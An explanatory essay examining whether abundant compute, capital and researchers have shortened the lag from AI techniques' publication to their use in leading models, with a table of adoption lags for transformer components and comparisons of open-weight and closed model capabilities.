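# Whether abundant computing power, money and researchers shorten the time from AI idea to deployment

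## What is the claim, and which delays does it concern?

The idea-to-deployment lag of an artificial intelligence (AI) technique is the time from its first public statement to its use in a released system. For much of the twentieth century, this lag lasted decades. Since 2017, some techniques have reached frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) within months of publication. Over the same period, the field gained far more computing power, money and researchers than it had ever had. Whether this growth caused the shorter lags is disputed.

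The dispute comes up mostly in forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One argument for a long wait is that present systems lack something fundamental, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after release, and that filling such a gap takes new ideas. New ideas in AI have taken decades to mature, so on this view transformative AI is probably decades away, however quickly current products improve.

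People who reject this argument usually accept that past ideas took a long time to reach deployment. They point out that in 2018 a researcher with a promising design had a small fraction of today's computing power, less mature programming tools, and few colleagues who knew how to spread one calculation over thousands of chips. They think researchers spent much of the old delay waiting for these things and will not have to wait for them with the next big idea. The more confident among them expect a new kind of system to go from obscure papers to dominance within a few years.

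Both sides can cite large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-1, its first GPT model, in June 2018 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Those seven years are short compared with the older delays, but spending in that period was exceptional, and sceptics still see no general intelligence. Anyone who expects a different design to overtake language models therefore has to explain why it would need less time. The obvious answer is that it would start with the resources of 2026, but that assumes resources shorten the delay, which is the claim in dispute.

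### How developers make a modern model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error in the output, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is this whole process, carried out on a cluster of chips, and it produces a set of parameters that the developer can release or build on. The computation used to produce a released model is its training compute, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the run for xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

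Researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, in June 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of words or pieces of words. At each layer, it calculates for every piece how much weight to give to other pieces, then combines their information. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. During training, a transformer can process all positions in a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. This is part of the reason extra hardware helped this design so much.

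Developers train a language model in phases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, defines pre-training as the initial phase, in which a model learns from large, general-purpose datasets. A language model usually does this by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the actual next word is the correct answer. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. On a mathematics problem, for instance, the score can depend on whether the final answer is right.

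### Five dates between an idea and its use

An AI technique passes through several stages from idea to deployment, and the length of the delay depends on which two stages you measure between. The transformer shows how these stages can be dated.

| Stage | Event that fixes the date | The transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | Someone describes the technique in public | June 2017, the Google paper |
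| Convincing demonstration | A result persuades other specialists that it works | June 2017, translation results in the same paper |
| Use in a frontier model | A developer trains one of the leading models with it | June 2018 at the latest, GPT-1 |
| Public release | People outside the developer can use the system | June 2018, when OpenAI released GPT-1 |
| Wide use | Large numbers of people or firms rely on it | November 2022 onwards, ChatGPT |

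The idea-to-deployment lag runs from the first statement of the idea to its public release, which is twelve months here. Measured to the launch of ChatGPT instead, the lag is almost five and a half years. That end date is also open to argument, because Google had started using a transformer called BERT in its search engine in 2019.

Moving the start date changes the lag far more. A transformer is a neural network, and the first computational model of a neuron dates from 1943, 79 years before ChatGPT. The same product can therefore illustrate a lag of months or of most of a century, depending on whether "the idea" is the transformer or neural networks in general. Either choice is reasonable. The short lag is the time developers took to adopt a new design within an established method, and the long one is the time the method took to become worth building on.

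Sceptics have the long figure in mind. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces neural networks from the 1943 model through a dominant form of artificial neuron in 1960 and a breakthrough in image labelling in 2012 to language models a decade later. He counts sixty years of research, which fits a start in 1960, but the total from 1943 is nearer eighty. His rule of thumb is that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software then typically takes another twenty or more to spread. He supports this rule with a few well-known cases rather than a systematic sample, so they are better evidence that long delays happen than of how common they are.

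His two intervals also cover the beginning and end of the process, from first statement to convincing demonstration and from release to wide use. The fast cases since 2017 are mostly fast in the middle stage, when a developer takes a technique that already works on a small scale and puts it into a leading model. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people measuring different stages.

### Three separate questions

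The claim that abundant resources shorten the time from AI idea to deployment can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The easiest question to check is whether developers adopt known ideas faster than they used to, because papers and model releases are dated, so measured adoption delays are the place to start. Resources plausibly matter here, since a laboratory with spare chips can test a published technique within days, and one with plenty of engineers can rebuild its training software around it. But developers can only adopt ideas that someone has already had.

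Whether new ideas arrive faster is a question about the output of research relative to the effort that goes in, which economists call the return to research. A field might spend ten times as much as before and find new ideas at the old rate, if each one is harder to find than the last. It might also adopt every new idea within a month. Discovery can therefore slow relative to effort while adoption stays quick, and an observer who looks only at release dates would miss the slowdown.

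How much resources can speed up AI progress may depend on whether the ideas still needed are incremental techniques or paradigm-level insights. An incremental technique fits into an existing design and training method. Better cleaning of the training text is a typical example. Stanford HAI credits pruning, deduplication and curation of data for the performance of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which comes close to Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Such work consists largely of trying variants and keeping what helps, and more chips and people let a laboratory try more variants at once. A paradigm-level insight changes what kind of system is built or how it learns. One example might be a way for a network to keep learning safely and cheaply throughout its working life. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will lead to such an insight, and it is much less clear that running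 more of them brings it proportionally closer.

Brooks himself allows that once a technology is solid in the laboratory, a gold rush often follows, in which major tweaks to essentially the same idea appear every six months or so. People on the other side describe the years since 2017 in similar terms. If he is right, recent speed and historical slowness are both real, and the forecast depends on what is still missing. If larger transformers and better training will be enough, the decades-long lags have little bearing on the forecast. If a fundamental insight is missing, the record of quick adoption helps estimate how fast laboratories would use it once they had it, but is little help in predicting when they would find it.

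### How fast the inputs are growing

"Resources" covers several things, and they have not grown at anything like the same rate.

Computing power has grown the most. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 (plausible range four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Part of the increase in compute comes from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4-fold a year. That leaves a factor of about 3.6 a year for more and better chips. This lengthening cannot continue much longer, because runs beyond about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and leading developers will reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continues.

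The world's stock of AI chips has grown a little more slowly than the largest training runs. Stanford HAI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far expanded faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

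None of these figures measures experimental compute, the computation used to try out ideas rather than to do the final training run. Experimental compute is the quantity that matters most for the claim about resources. A larger stock of chips allows more of it but doesn't guarantee it, because developers also need chips to serve their customers.

Capital spending has climbed steeply too. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). They are on track to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 level, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The companies' own forecasts add up to about the same. They are about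 $220 billion for Amazon and about $170 billion for Microsoft, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), and $195–205 billion for Alphabet and $135–145 billion for Meta, according to IBTimes Australia.

The dollar totals are only a rough guide to how much computing power AI gains. Most, but not all, of the money goes to AI, and part of the increase reflects higher component prices. Mint reports that memory prices have "skyrocketed". On the other hand, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. It is also uncertain how long the companies can sustain this spending. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, double the amount a year earlier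 and $14 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey of fund managers cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52 per cent expected at least one of the large AI infrastructure companies to announce a cut within six months.

Staffing at the leading laboratories is the hardest input to measure. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, so the people who matter most for adoption work inside firms, and a firm's total headcount is a poor measure of how many there are. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had about 204,760 employees in the autumn of 2026, an increase of 7.7 per cent, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report on the company's results. That number includes advertising sales and cloud support staff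 as well as researchers, so Alphabet's AI groups may well have grown much faster than the company as a whole.

Publication counts give a rough picture of the wider research community. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI papers published each year rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, with growth of 6.3 per cent in 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) shows that AI's share of all computer science papers nearly doubled over the decade to 2023, from 21.6 to 41.8 per cent. The newer edition gives 40.9 per cent for 2024, so the share may have stopped rising. These counts cover only English-language papers, don't adjust for quality, and exclude research that companies don't publish.

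Over those eleven years the paper count grew by about 9 per cent a year on average. Frontier training compute grows by about 400 per cent a year, and the capital spending of the four large companies is set to grow by about 75 per cent in 2026. So the abundance is mainly of chips and the money to buy them. If the old delays came from a shortage of computing power, they should have shrunk a great deal by now. The growth in papers gives much less reason to expect this if the delays came from a shortage of people with the right idea.

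## How fast do published techniques reach leading AI models?

When leading developers adopt a published technique, they usually do so within a year. For the twelve techniques in the table below, the median delay between the first public description and a rival's use in a leading model is eight and a half months. One of the twelve, the sparse mixture-of-experts layer, took almost seven years.

Each lag runs from the first public paper or post to the release of the first leading model whose developer documented the technique. A model is "leading" if it was among the most capable open-weight models of its day, or better. The table would be nearly empty if it included only frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best systems. A "rival" is any developer other than the inventor. The release dates come mostly from Epoch AI's table of models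 and from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight designs. Each lag is a difference in calendar months, so it can be off by up to a month.

Several of the techniques reduce the memory or computation needed for attention, the step in which a transformer weighs pieces of text against each other. While it writes, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every piece of text so far. It keeps several sets of them because attention runs in parallel copies called heads. The keys and values take up scarce chip memory. Both the memory they need and the work of comparing each new piece with all the earlier ones grow with the length of the text.

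| Technique | What it does | First public description | Inventor's first leading model, with lag | Rival's first leading model, with lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts layer | Splits part of the network into many "experts" and runs only a few for each piece of text | January 2017, Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024: 85 months | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023: 83 months |
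| Rotary position embeddings | Encode position by rotating pairs of the numbers that attention compares | April 2021, Zhuiyi Technology | None | LLaMA, February 2023: 22 months |
| Compute-optimal ("Chinchilla") scaling | Sets how much training text to use for a model of a given size | March 2022, DeepMind | Chinchilla, never released | LLaMA, February 2023: 11 months |
| FlashAttention | Reorders the attention calculation so that chips move less data to and from memory | May 2022, Stanford and others | None | LLaMA, February 2023: 9 months |
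| Grouped-query attention | Makes several heads share one set of keys and values | May 2023, Google | Not disclosed for Gemini | Llama 2 70B, July 2023: 2 months |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate grading model | May 2023, Stanford | None | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, December 2023: 7 months |
| Group relative policy optimisation | Scores each attempt at a task against the average of a group of attempts | February 2024, DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: 3 months | Qwen2.5, September 2024: 7 months |
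| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses keys and values before storing them | May 2024, DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: 0 months | Kimi K2, July 2025: 14 months |
| Muon optimiser | Evens out each parameter update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it | December 2024, Keller Jordan and others | None | Kimi K2, July 2025: 7 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Picks out the earlier pieces of text that matter and attends only to those | September 2025, DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025: 0 months | GLM-5, February 2026: 5 months |
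| Kimi Delta Attention | Replaces the growing store in most layers with a memory of fixed size | October 2025, Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026: 9 months | GLM multimodal model, August 2026: 10 months |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Carry several parallel streams of information between layers and limit how they mix | December 2025, DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026: 4 months | GLM multimodal model, August 2026: 8 months |

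### How solid is the median?

The median time for rivals barely depends on any single case. It falls from 8.5 months to 8 without mixture-of-experts layers, and to 7.5 without rotary embeddings as well. Dropping the two quickest cases instead, grouped-query attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, raises it to 9.5. The mean is much less stable. Removing mixture-of-experts layers alone lowers it from about 15 months to about 9.

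For laboratories that invented the technique themselves, the median delay is 3.5 months, but this is based on only six cases. Excluding mixture-of-experts layers lowers it to 3 months, and also excluding Kimi Delta Attention lowers it to 1.5. Excluding only the two cases with no delay raises it to 6.5. Those two cases, latent attention and sparse attention, show no delay mostly because DeepSeek announced them together with models that already used them, so the months of work between idea and announcement aren't counted.

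The median is stable, but it can still mislead. The twelve end dates for rivals come from only seven releases, so the lags aren't independent. Three of the dates come from LLaMA, a model family from Meta. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described, and Meta published its design in detail. Part of the 22-month lag for rotary embeddings is a delay in release rather than adoption, because Google had already used them in PaLM, which it announced in April 2022 but did not release at the time.

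The two-month figure for grouped-query attention looks too short for the opposite reason. Meta says it trained the Llama 2 family between January and July 2023, and the paper on the technique appeared in late May, so Meta's engineers probably knew of the idea, or had arrived at it themselves, before the paper came out.

The choice of start date matters more than either of these. Grouped-query attention generalises multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer of Google described in November 2019 and in which all heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's hyper-connections modify a ByteDance design from September 2024. If we measure from the earlier ideas, the two lags become 44 and 23 months, and the median for all twelve rises to 10.5 months. I would take from the table only that the typical lag is somewhere between seven and eleven months.

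Developers don't always keep following a technique they have adopted. The Chinchilla rule prescribes roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and the largest LLaMA model came close to that ratio. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers were training recent open-weight models on about 20 times more data per parameter than the rule suggests.

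### What it takes to adopt someone else's technique

The best-documented recent adoption is GLM-5's use of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The technique adds a small network, the indexer, which scores earlier tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) so that the model can attend only to the highest-scoring ones. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University added it to a base model that they had already trained with ordinary attention (*GLM-5*, 2026). After 1,000 warm-up steps, they continued training on 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of GLM-5's total training budget of 28.5 trillion. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same conversion.

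The team reports that sparse attention cuts the attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The team also calls the method "lossless by construction", but its results only roughly support that claim. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted base model gained about six points on one question-answering test and lost about three on another.

Techniques from different sources can also clash. GLM-5 combines DeepSeek's latent attention with the Muon optimiser. In early experiments, this combination scored lower than grouped-query attention, by 4.4 points on a reasoning test and 5 points on a programming test. The team closed about two-thirds of each gap by applying Muon to each attention head separately. *Motif 3* (2026) describes other problems with Muon. Engineers at the Korean developer Motif Technologies had to spread its calculations over many chips without repeating them,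 keep its working data within chip memory, and stop attention scores from growing out of control. For the last problem, they used a fix that Moonshot had developed for Kimi K2.

The first rival to adopt a technique can also do so well before the rest. After GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the technique appeared in Tencent's Hy4 in August 2026, a Mistral model in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash in November, by Raschka's dates. The November models came about fourteen months after DeepSeek first released the technique. Meituan, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team instead built their own forms of sparse attention, a kind of partial borrowing that the table cannot measure.

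Ideas that emerged during 2026 seem to be spreading at least as quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 began to reuse the indexer's choices across neighbouring layers, which further reduces the computation that sparse attention needs. Tencent's Hy4 had a version of the same technique by late August. Tencent may have developed it independently, since it is a fairly natural next step for any developer running an indexer in every layer. Upstage, another Korean developer, released a large model with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention five days before the date Raschka gives for Moonshot's own Kimi K3.

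### Why mixture-of-experts layers took seven years

The idea of dividing work among expert networks dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed a model that consisted entirely of such a mixture. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the mixture into a layer that fits inside a larger network. For an input x, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

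where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that a small gating network gives to that expert. They set all but the few largest weights to zero. An expert with a weight of zero needs no computation, so a model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one word.

In early tests, a version with 4,096 experts had 24 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than ordinary models that used about the same computation per word. It also beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6 per cent as much computation.

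Shazeer and colleagues also explained why earlier attempts to run only part of a network had disappointed, and most of their reasons continued to matter after 2017. One reason is that chips work efficiently only on large batches. If the gating network sends each of b examples to k of n experts, each expert receives about kb/n examples on average. With 1,024 examples and 4 of 256 experts in use, each expert receives an average of only 16. Solving this by pooling batches requires many chips.

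The experts are also on different chips, so data must be sent to them over the network. A cluster's arithmetic capacity can be thousands of times greater than its network capacity, which leaves chips idle unless each expert does a lot of computation on the data it receives.

The gating network also tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts train faster, so it picks them even more often, and the others are wasted. To counter this, the 2017 team added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the total weight each expert receives. A second penalty evened out the number of examples per expert. Finally, the extra capacity is of little use without a very large training set, and earlier work had used sets of at most 600,000 images.

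Shazeer and colleagues thought they had dealt with all of this. They had trained on clusters of 16 to 32 chips and expected a trillion-parameter model to be possible "by adding more hardware". But they had put their layer into an older kind of language network, five months before the transformer appeared. Google moved the design into a transformer with its GShard system in June 2020, and its Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters in January 2021. The Switch Transformer's developers still blamed complexity, communication costs and unstable training for the slow uptake, and they simplified the gating by sending each token to a single expert. Engineers were also still writing the software needed to run such layers efficiently; Tutel, one of the systems cited in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), dates from June 2022.

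Mixture-of-experts models also had a commercial drawback. They save computation but not memory, because every expert has to be kept in memory in case the gating network picks it. An ordinary model of the same quality is simpler to train and fits on fewer chips. Saving computation matters most to developers with very large training runs or very many users, and few had either before 2022.

A shortage of hardware clearly caused part of the delay, but I doubt it was the main cause at Google. The company had enough chips for a trillion-parameter run by January 2021, but took another three years to release a leading model that it acknowledged was of this type. During that time its researchers worked mostly on routing, balance and stability, which are problems of method. More chips presumably helped them test solutions faster. According to widespread but unconfirmed reports, OpenAI's GPT-4 used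 this design in March 2023, which would cut the lag from 83 months to 74.

After Mixtral, the design spread quickly. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026. The eight largest use mixture-of-experts layers, and the other two have only about 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 routed experts for each token. The title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) suggests that researchers are still working on the balancing problem.

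### Which techniques are missing

The table contains only techniques that leading developers adopted, so its median measures how long adoption takes when a technique succeeds. Most published techniques presumably never reach a leading model. If the table included twelve of those alongside its twelve successes, half the lags would have no end date and there would be no finite median.

GLM-5's developers published test results for some of the techniques they rejected, which laboratories rarely do. Before adopting DeepSeek's sparse attention, they tested other forms of attention that need less computation on a model with 9 billion parameters. In one, half the layers were limited to a window of nearby text, and the score on a long-text test fell by 30 points at 128,000 tokens. Using a search to choose those layers reduced the drop to about 6 points. Two variants of linear attention, which avoids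 comparing every pair of tokens, lost about 11 and 8 points. In a separate trial on another model, DeepSeek's method lost less than half a point after full training. The comparison is imperfect because the base models differed, but it shows that the laboratory considered several published ideas and adopted one.

Secrecy at closed laboratories distorts the lags and is hard to correct for. OpenAI or Anthropic may have used some of these techniques months before any open-weight developer did, in which case the true lag to first use is shorter than the table shows. They have probably also invented techniques they never described, which have no public start date.

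The data on recent techniques are also biased towards short lags, because slower adoptions haven't happened yet. A technique published in December 2025, for example, can't show a lag of more than 11 months by November 2026. For the same reason, a version of this table compiled in early 2020 would have left out mixture-of-experts layers. This bias may explain some or all of the apparent halving in the median lag to a rival's model, which is 16.5 months for the four techniques published before 2023, 7 months for the five from 2023 and 2024, and 8 months for the three from 2025.

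A rough correction is to count only adoptions that took 11 months or less. The medians for the three periods are then 10, 7 and 8 months. Most of the apparent speed-up disappears, and the rest could easily be chance because each group has only two to four cases. The table is good evidence that adoption within a year is now common, but weak evidence that adoption has become faster since the early 2020s. It shows no further speed-up since 2023.

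### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Capability scores also indicate how quickly advances spread, even when developers don't disclose their methods. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier measurement, for January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months and about 7 points.

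The four-month figure relies on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the best estimate of the open-weight model's score has to be higher, the average gap grows to six months. The choice of rule matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro five months earlier. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about 8 points.

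Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their most capable models.

Other measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models mostly fall between three and seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used a different index, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the same model four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a cybersecurity gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The gap was once much longer by at least one test. Open-weight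 models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the set of machine-learning tasks used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

None of these figures measures the time from idea to deployment, because an open-weight developer can match a closed model from several months earlier without learning how its rival built it. It can instead use more computing power, better data or training on that model's own answers. The figures do limit how much secrecy can help, since any techniques the closed laboratories are withholding, together with their extra chips and data, have recently kept their released models only about three to seven months ahead of open-weight ones.

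## Did resources cause the shorter delays, or did something else?

Leading laboratories now often adopt a rival's technique within a year, and they have far more chips and money than they had ten years ago. But several other changes over roughly the same period could each have shortened the delay. Most language-model developers now build on the same design, use the same free software, post papers online before peer review, compare models on the same tests, and deliver products over the internet.

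| What changed | When it became normal in AI | Which delay it could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common tests | Mid-1980s in speech and language research | From a claim to convincing evidence |
| Products delivered over the internet | Late 1990s | From a finished system to its users |
| Fast growth in computing power for neural networks | From about 2012 | From a paper to a leading model, through quicker trials |
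| Papers posted before review | Mid-2010s | From an invention to its first public description |
| Free software for building neural networks | 2015 to 2017 | From a description to a working copy |
| A common design, the transformer | 2018 to 2020 in language | From a working copy to a leading model |

The dates are rough, but they weaken two of the explanations. Common tests and internet delivery were both normal well before 2017, so neither can fully explain a change that came afterwards. Internet delivery also mainly speeds up the release of a finished model. It helps explain how ChatGPT reached so many people so quickly, but very little of the eight and a half months that a rival typically takes to get from someone else's paper to its own model.

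### A common design makes a technique easy to try

If two laboratories train transformers, engineers at one can copy a component from the other without changing most of their own system. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that GPT-2 (2019) is still structurally similar to DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025). Developers have replaced the method of encoding position, the arrangement of keys and values, and the activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer), but the structure around these parts is much the same.

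A component can fit into an existing model without improving it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most brought no improvement. The researchers suspected that many of the changes had helped only in the code and on the tasks their inventors used.

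Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 altered versions on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, then compared average scores on 12 tests. Six versions beat the standard model by more than twice its usual variation between runs, six did worse by more than that margin, and seven fell within it. Testing 19 changes at once can produce a few good results by luck. When they corrected for this, only two improvements remained statistically significant, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

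The test may be too harsh because it did not adjust the settings to suit each change. Hyper-connections lost two points at the smaller model size, and training broke down at the larger one. Yet DeepSeek's modified version was in a rival's leading model within eight months of publication. Zhao and colleagues had left out part of the original hyper-connections design because their shared code could not accommodate it. Even among transformers, adopting a component can require rebuilding the parts around it.

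A good fit doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. QK-Norm rescales two of the quantities that attention compares, which helps keep training stable. It takes only a few lines of code, and it raised scores at both sizes in the Tencent tests. Researchers described it in 2020, when the transformer was already standard, but it reached the open-weight language models that Raschka describes only in 2024 and 2025. Developers may have had little use for it until their models were large enough for unstable training to become expensive. The common design probably shortened the delay for many techniques, but it doesn't explain why some still took years to be adopted.

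### How spare computing power helps

Most changes fail, so a laboratory has to screen many of them, and resources directly help it do so. It can try each change on a small model, test the promising ones again on a larger model, and risk a full training run only on those that keep working.

Each of the smaller Tencent trials took about 16 hours on a machine with eight chips, which would cost roughly $250 to $400 at a rental price of two or three dollars per chip-hour. Testing all 20 versions would take a laboratory about two weeks with one such machine, but less than a day with 20. The larger trials took about three days on two machines. They were worth running because the version that scored best at 3 billion parameters had come only seventh at 1.2 billion. The small trials were a better guide to whether a change helped than to how much it helped.

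Such screening was not feasible in 2012. AlexNet, the network behind that year's breakthrough in image labelling, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. One small Tencent trial used about 350 times as much computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. AlexNet's two cards would have taken around five years to run it, even if the model had fitted in their memory.

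This comparison overstates the benefit of modern hardware, though. In 2012, those few days on two cards produced the best image-labelling network in the world, so anyone with a well-equipped desktop computer could test a change at full size. Almost nobody can do that today. Laboratories need a series of increasingly large trials partly because their final models have grown so much, and some of the extra computing power only makes up for that growth.

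Trials also account for little of the present lag. Screening takes two weeks of the eight and a half months, and most of the rest presumably goes on adapting software, waiting for the next large training run and carrying it out. A laboratory that already has enough chips for its trials would save only days by adding more.

Money may have a larger effect on delays through competition. When rivals are only a few months behind, a developer that ignores a more efficient form of attention for a year risks losing customers to one that adopts it. More capital lets more companies keep competing, which makes waiting riskier. This effect is plausible but hard to measure separately from everything else the money pays for.

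### Open code, early papers and shared tests

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, attributes the shorter delays mostly to research habits. He argues that ideas spread fast when a field shares its data, shares code that others can rerun, and competes on public tests. If any one of these is missing, progress slows. In a contest without shared code, for example, few people learn how the winner succeeded. With all three in place, a researcher can rerun and alter another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

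He has seen this happen without a boom in chips. Seurat, a free program for analysing gene activity in single cells, became almost compulsory in its field over a few of his project meetings. He thinks it beat its competitors largely because it was the easiest to use. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that convenience alone can make a method spread quickly.

Another of his examples suggests that resources did matter. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have held open contests since 1994, and by his account they followed all three habits rigorously and improved gradually. Then DeepMind entered with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources" and won. Twenty-five years of openness had not produced as large an improvement, though DeepMind's AlphaFold system also contained new ideas, so computing power doesn't explain all of it.

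Donoho also believes that other methods would have improved as much as deep learning did if they had received the same thousands of hires and billions of dollars. If so, money mattered a great deal, whichever method it funded. In 2023 he expected that scaling would soon stop yielding gains, because he thought training costs could not rise another hundredfold in the next decade. At the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, they would rise a hundredfold in less than four years.

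Code sharing has become more common in AI, but progress has been uneven. *OpenML* (2014), a paper on a platform for sharing experiments, describes a field that published most of its work only as papers, often without the code or data needed to rerun it. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites an estimate that only a third of researchers share data and that fewer share source code. Outside AI, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication study in which 38 per cent of the shared code was unusable. The average AI paper may not matter much to the question of shorter delays, because FlashAttention and Muon, two of the techniques that spread quickly, both came with working code.

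The effect of posting papers early is easier to put a limit on. In June 2017, the transformer paper went up on arXiv, a free server for papers that have not yet passed review, six months before its conference presentation. Posting early can give rivals a head start of around half a year, which is valuable but far too little to cut a delay from decades to months. It also doesn't shorten the lag from idea to deployment, which only starts once the idea is public.

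### Old paradigms and new components

Much of the apparent speed-up comes from comparing different kinds of idea. Neural networks took most of a century to reach deployment, while FlashAttention took nine months. FlashAttention speeds up a calculation that developers already did, so it had many users ready when it appeared, whereas the first model neuron had none.

The same problem affects a well-known list of older lags. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross dates six famous advances between 1994 and 2015. On average, the main algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the advance and the main dataset was less than three. He suggests that a lack of data, rather than of algorithms, had held AI back. That may be partly right, but people often build a dataset for the task itself, so it is bound to be recent. Five of the six advances also used a variant of the old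 algorithm, and someone had to invent that variant first.

Google's translation software is one of the six. Its statistical method was 17 years old in 2005, but the system also depended on a way of tuning translation programs that Franz Och had published in July 2003, before he joined Google. Google released the Arabic–English version to the public in April 2006, so the lag is 17 years or less than three, depending on which idea you count. For GoogLeNet, an image-labelling network on the same list, the lag is 25 years counted from convolutional networks, but about nine months counted from a component that Google's researchers took from a December 2013 paper.

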